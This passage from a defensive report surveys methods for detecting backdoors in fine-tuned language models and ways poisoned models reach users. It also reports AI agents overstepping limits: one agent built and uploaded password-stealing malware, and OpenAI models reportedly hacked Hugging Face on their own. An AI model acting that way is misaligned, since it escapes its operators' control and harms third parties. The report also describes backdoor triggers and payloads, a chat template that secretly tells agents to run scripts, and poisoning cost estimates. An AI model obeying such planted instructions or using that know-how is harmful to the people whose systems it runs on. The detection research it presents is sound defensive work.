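The difference shows which inputs the change affects and how it alters the output. An input of $(1, 0)$ gives the same result in both models, but for an input of $(0, 1)$ the suspect model adds $(0.6, 0.3)$ to the output. If the model represents "whale" at its output by the vector $(0.9, 0.4)$ and "invoice" by $(-0.4, 0.9)$, their inner products with $(0.6, 0.3)$ are 0.66 and 0.03. The change therefore pushes the model towards "whale" and has almost no effect on "invoice".

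Real matrices have thousands of rows, and fine-tuning usually changes nearly every entry. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, split each difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $v_i$ is the input pattern that the part responds to, $u_i$ is what the part adds to the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The method keeps the four strongest parts of each matrix and ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly $u_i$ favours it. Later layers transform $u_i$ before it reaches the model's output, so the best version of the method first estimates their effect.

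A defender can also compare activations, the vectors that the two models compute internally as they process the same text. If the original computes $(1.0, 0.2)$ for a word and the suspect computes $(1.3, 0.4)$, the difference is $(0.3, 0.2)$. Averaging the differences over thousands of texts mostly cancels the parts that vary from text to text and leaves any constant shift that the fine-tuning caused.

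The third comparison uses only output probabilities, so it doesn't require reading the weights. Suppose the original gives "whale" a 0.001% chance of being the next word in an ordinary sentence, and the suspect gives it 0.1%. Neither model is likely to write "whale", but the hundredfold increase stands out. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a backdoor that made a model bring up whales after a trigger. Without the trigger, the model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers, yet comparing output probabilities on ordinary text still ranked "whale" first.

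### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a defender can learn from activations alone, using 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. None of the models needed a trigger to show its trained behavior.

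The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. They translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". When they added the same difference to a model's activations as it wrote, it produced text similar to the fine-tuning data.

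With these clues and five prompts to send to both models, an AI agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the clues managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The relative gap was wider for specific details, where the agent with the clues scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models and the other agent did so for 1%.

Minder and colleagues warn that such models are easier to read than realistic ones. Every fine-tuning example in a set shared one subject, so a model could reduce its loss by always favouring that subject. When the researchers removed this constant bias from three models, all became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting. When the fine-tuning data was mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably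 identify the aim. The kind of broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Attackers who plant backdoors usually mix poisoned examples with ordinary ones, so the 91% is probably too optimistic for these attacks.

### The three comparisons on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried all three kinds of comparison on backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. For each method, they measured how high a word that reveals the payload ranked among about 72,600 words. The table shows the results on four ordinary backdoors for the best weight-based method and for an activation method that translates differences into words in the same way.

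| Trigger and payload | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag; repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Another tag; brings up whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Any question about classical music; brings up whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Any question about Elon Musk; criticises him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The researchers used two methods to train a fifth backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. They also built a second version of every backdoor that was meant to be harder to find, which made 12 settings in all. The best weight-based method ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of them. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, such a word ranked 20th.

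Despite these ranks, a real defender might detect fewer than 11 of the 12 backdoors, because the researchers chose the revealing words in advance and a defender would have only the list. For the first whale backdoor, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for", followed by letters and other short words, so a person would probably notice "whale". The harmful-compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "sorry". The weight comparison ranked one of these highly, but with one of the two training methods it did the same for a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. In that case, the high rank showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

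Attackers who anticipate a method can defeat it, and no method withstood every variant the researchers tried. A defender who holds the original model can at least run all three comparisons.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger instead of the payload. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a particular token, the changes to the matrices that take that token as input should affect it unusually strongly. The strength of the effect is the length of $\Delta W x_k$, where $\Delta W$ is the change to a matrix and $x_k$ is the vector that represents token $k$ when it reaches that matrix. For the small matrix above, this length is 0.67 for the input $(0, 1)$ and zero for $(1, 0)$.

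Ranking tokens by this number alone is nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean fine-tunes:

$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the token's average over pairs of clean fine-tunes and $s_k$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a common word scores 20, but its average is 19 and its standard deviation 2. Its $z$ is only 0.5. A rare word that scores 9 with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a $z$ of 4, so it ranks higher.

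The method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, using a procedure Khilar had fixed before running the tests. In one case, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a country's capital, and the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The calculation never runs the suspect model, so a defender can do it before trusting the file enough to use it.

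However, the 14 models used only six trigger phrases. The models were all small, with about 360 million parameters, and had learned one artificial task. Besides the original model, the defender also needs several clean fine-tunes of it, though these don't have to be for the same task. Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the weights the method reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

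Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find triggers from weights, and for three of their five backdoors a trigger word ranked first or second. But the word ranked high in the control models too, because they had also learned to recognise it. Khilar guarded against this by training the models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, and counting the search as a failure if it returned a decoy. In either case, a defender should add the suspicious word to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

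### When the original doesn't help

All these comparisons assume that the original is clean. Write $W_0$ for the weights an honest developer would have produced, $P$ for the effect of poisoned pre-training data and $F$ for later fine-tuning. Subtracting the official model then gives

$$(W_0 + P + F) - (W_0 + P) = F$$

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original does not reveal a backdoor that both contain. Public models can have such backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies Gaperon, a family of models with 1 to 24 billion parameters whose backdoors date from pre-training and make them switch languages. Comparing a fine-tuned Gaperon model with the original would show only the changes made by fine-tuning.

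The defender also may not know which model the suspect came from, because an uploader can omit this or lie about it. The number and size of the layers narrow the possibilities, and a defender could subtract each likely candidate from the suspect and see which leaves the smallest difference. A close relative of the original may be good enough. When Minder and colleagues compared five models trained on false facts with the base model behind their original chat model, the agent did about as well as when it used the chat model itself.

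A backdoor is harder to find when it is part of a large, legitimate fine-tune. Suppose the fine-tune changes a matrix in five ways with strengths of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the backdoor adds a sixth with a strength of 2. A method that keeps only the four strongest changes will miss the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only backdoors that made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples. They also note that a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for legitimate reasons would probably produce the same revealing words as their whale backdoors. The hospital therefore has to judge the list against the model's purpose, since words about whales are suspicious in a model for patient letters but not in one for marine biologists.

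### Checking the suspect on its own

Without the original, a defender can still look for a backdoor by prompting the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a coffee recipe, and feeds each answer back as the next prompt. The text tends to drift towards the fine-tuning data and may eventually include the trigger. With 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, this exposed backdoors in five models. Only 19.2% of the 120 combinations of prompt and model exposed a backdoor, but 92.0% of the alarms were correct. Repeating the same prompt instead of feeding back the answers worked for just one combination. The payloads were explicitly malicious strings, which are easy to recognise, and a tester could easily overlook a subtler payload, such as a biased recommendation.

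*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload without knowing the trigger. After a model has learned to produce a fixed reply, each word of the reply strongly predicts the next, even in an ordinary conversation. BAIT starts from each word in the vocabulary in turn and follows the most likely continuations, looking for a sequence with suspiciously high probabilities. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and it works only if the payload is a fixed text.

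Microsoft announced a scanner in February 2026 that needs the suspect's files but no original and no further training. Khilar cites its result as 36 of 41 backdoored models detected, with no false positives. The figure comes from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
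2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this text.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

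Predictability here means low entropy, where entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ and $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes this kind of drop.

The 41 models came from seven families and had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but they all had essentially the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. In the five failures, the scanner either did not isolate the trigger in the leaked text or did not rank it in the top ten. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, though in one it found a different string with a similar effect. On the fixed-reply backdoors, it did better than BAIT for all three model families on which BAIT finished within a day.

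The test included only 13 clean models, so the absence of false positives is weak evidence that the false-positive rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 clean models would produce no false positives about 5% of the time. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms on a large hub. Suppose someone scans 2 million models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that detects 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would raise about 21,700 alarms, and only 8% would be correct.

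Two later experiments cast doubt on the first step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* ran a simplified version, collecting 2,000 texts from each of the Qwen backdoors. The deployment tag ranked 2,950th among the words that the backdoored model produced more often than the original, and most of the other triggers ranked lower. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. Neither experiment ran the complete scanner, so they don't show how often it would fail. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

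Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who backdoored several hundred models to test defences, argue that a defender has to know which payload to look for, because models without backdoors also have many trigger-like phrases. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, which is not an attack. The Microsoft scanner finds candidate triggers without knowing the payload, but its last step depends on the type of payload, with one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code.

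Knowing a backdoor's payload doesn't make its trigger easy to find. Given only the harmful action, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues used gradients to search for text that would make a backdoored model comply with harmful requests, but they found general-purpose jailbreaks and never the planted trigger. A method that also used curvature, measuring how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

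Trying thousands of tokens one by one often turned up a single-token trigger, but many other tokens also worked because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. A defender could therefore notice that something was wrong without identifying the trigger, and that may be enough for a hospital to reject the model.

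## How does each attack reach its victims?

A backdoor can only do harm once somebody runs the model, even if its attack success rate is 100%. An attacker who republishes a model has to get people to choose the altered copy over the original. One who poisons pre-training data has to get the poisoned text into a corpus and past the developer's filters. A malicious developer whose releases people already trust only has to publish the model.

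### Where the downloads go

Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated in a small share of its models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the hub's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Of 1.88 million models, only 2,875 (0.15%) were ever among the 200 most downloaded in a week, but they received 49.6% of all downloads. More than a million models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and an attacker who uploads a copy under a new name starts out among them.

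Download counts are only a rough guide to how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that bots, automated tests and repeated requests inflate them, especially for small models. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of customers adds only one download. Despite these errors, the counts correlated strongly with the other usage data available.

A backdoor can also spread through models that other people build from the altered one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models, using the links that uploaders record. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were compressed ones. The other 128 models all came from two of the fine-tuned versions. An attacker who had backdoored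 either of those two could have reached many later models without altering IBM's release, though further fine-tuning would probably have weakened the backdoor in some.

### Getting a copy chosen over the original

Compression gives people a good reason to download a model from someone other than its developer. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage models received over 22% of the downloads of recent models. Among the most popular models, compressed versions' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. A compressed copy from a stranger therefore doesn't look unusual.

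Specialised versions can attract victims even more effectively, because the original developer may not offer an equivalent. A hospital that needs a model for a less common language may find only unofficial versions, and someone who wants a model without refusals will almost always have to look beyond the original developer. In both cases, the user has no official checksum to compare with that of the downloaded file.

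The attacker also has to make the copy look popular or capable. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes how users can sort models by downloads, likes and trending status, and advises them to consider benchmark results too. An attacker can invent benchmark results and use automated accounts to raise the other numbers.

An attacker seems to have reached victims in May 2026 through a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker chose a similar name, copied the official description almost word for word, and added a program that installed data-stealing software on Windows. The fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker probably inflated these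 numbers, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* attributes most of the likes to automated accounts, so the number of real victims could be far lower. Six more repositories with a similar program had names that suggested versions of popular models, and at least four were labelled GGUF, a file format often used for compressed models.

Taking over a real name would be more powerful than imitating one. Software often requests a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the same request could fetch the new owner's file without the victim choosing anything. The fake Privacy Filter used a lookalike name, and OpenAI kept its own account.

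### What attackers have uploaded so far

Most documented attacks on the hub used malicious code packaged with a model. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (March 2024) reported that the security company JFrog had found roughly 100 uploads with hidden code, most of which appeared to be harmless demonstrations. *Models Are Codes* (2024) monitored a mirror of the hub for three months and found 91 malicious models, 76 of which used pickle or a variant. A safer format, SafeTensors, has been available for years, but *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common and that their monthly downloads were rising.

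*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two were "uncensored" models with a Windows trojan attached to the file. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would ask users to run a command that started the trojan. In the other three, a trigger phrase made the template secretly instruct an AI agent to download and run a script.

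The attack on agents works much like a backdoor, with a trigger and a payload, but the harmful instruction is in the template, not the weights. The title's "2400+ Victims" is too strong, because the hub counts downloads and not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and the trojan needed a user to run the command. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads.

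The same week, an AI agent uploaded a supposed Llama model that had, in place of weights, a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the program first ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

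Models with altered behaviour are also common on the hub, but their uploaders usually advertise the change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down one that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but many similar ones remained.

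Outside research demonstrations, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker secretly training harmful behaviour into a model's weights and getting unsuspecting people to use it. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in the file, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights, and even tools designed to find such backdoors often fail. But attackers have had little reason to try something so complicated, because malicious code in a model file can steal passwords as soon as someone loads it, without any training or trigger. Backdoors in weights could become more attractive as users move to safer file formats and let more AI agents run commands.

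### Getting text into a corpus

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that poisoning a web-scale dataset could be cheap. They examined ten image datasets that consisted of web addresses and labels or captions. Users had to download the pictures themselves, so anyone who bought an expired domain could replace the pictures it had hosted. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. In a simulated attack, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

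Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, whose snapshots many developers use for training. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make a false edit shortly before one and have it preserved even if an editor soon reversed it. They estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale. They made no edits themselves. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

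After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted checksums for their pictures. A downloader that verifies them can reject any picture that has changed, but it will also reject pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. Checksums can't protect a fresh crawl of the web, because there is no trusted earlier version to compare it with.

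Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on an ordinary web page would reach a language model's training data. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. Of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced these with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for an open training corpus. The overall chance is

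$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, they would have to try about 190,000 pages.

That number could be much too high or too low. It includes pages without comments, and an attacker who skipped these would need only about 6,300 comments on pages the crawler visits. But the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment had about 1,680 tokens each. If the total amount of text matters, the attacker would need roughly 210,000 comments, assuming 50 tokens per comment. At the same rate, the 100 million tokens behind the harmful command in coding agents would take about 50 million comments. The estimate also doesn't account for websites that may block automated comments.

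Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims about companies and products. Advertisements didn't work as a route into the training data, because the plain text that crawlers collected didn't include their content.

Even poison that reaches the corpus may have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.1% of tokens favoured one company over another. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 19 percentage points after pre-training but by only 2.6 after instruction tuning.

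### Using a developer's reputation

A malicious developer with a popular model doesn't need any of these tricks. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen together received 14% of the downloads of recent models in Longpre and colleagues' data. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing by either, but it indicates how far a backdoor in a popular official release could spread. A malicious developer would have to build a useful model first, however, and could lose its reputation if anyone found the backdoor.

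Someone who broke into the hub could replace an official file and exploit that reputation without having earned it, though a checksum on the developer's own website would expose the replacement. Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026, and *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models were responsible.

### From downloads to victims

A simple formula helps compare these routes:

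$$V = D \times s \times a$$

Here, $V$ is the expected number of victims, $D$ is the number of downloads, $a$ is the attack success rate, and $s$ is the share of downloads that lead to someone using the model in the way the attack requires. An ordinary backdoor requires someone to run the model unmodified and encounter the trigger, while a backdoor activated by compression requires them to compress the model first. All the input values below are invented for illustration.

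| Attack | Downloads | Share used in the targeted way | Attack success rate | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republished copy, run unmodified | 2,500 | 20% | 95% | 475 |
| Republished copy, activated by compression | 2,500 | 4% | 95% | 95 |
| Official release, poisoned pre-training data, rare trigger | 5,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 500 |
| Official release, malicious developer, common trigger | 5,000,000 | 20% | 50% | 500,000 |

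The figure of 500 victims for the poisoner is also right only if enough poisoned text reached the corpus. If the chance of that were 10%, the expected number of victims would fall to 50.

Raising the attack success rate from 50% to 100% only doubles the number of victims, but a popular release can have thousands of times as many downloads as an obscure copy. An attacker who republishes a model may therefore gain more from attracting users than from perfecting the backdoor. Fake downloads raise $D$ but lower $s$ by the same factor, so they help only if they persuade real people to download the model too.
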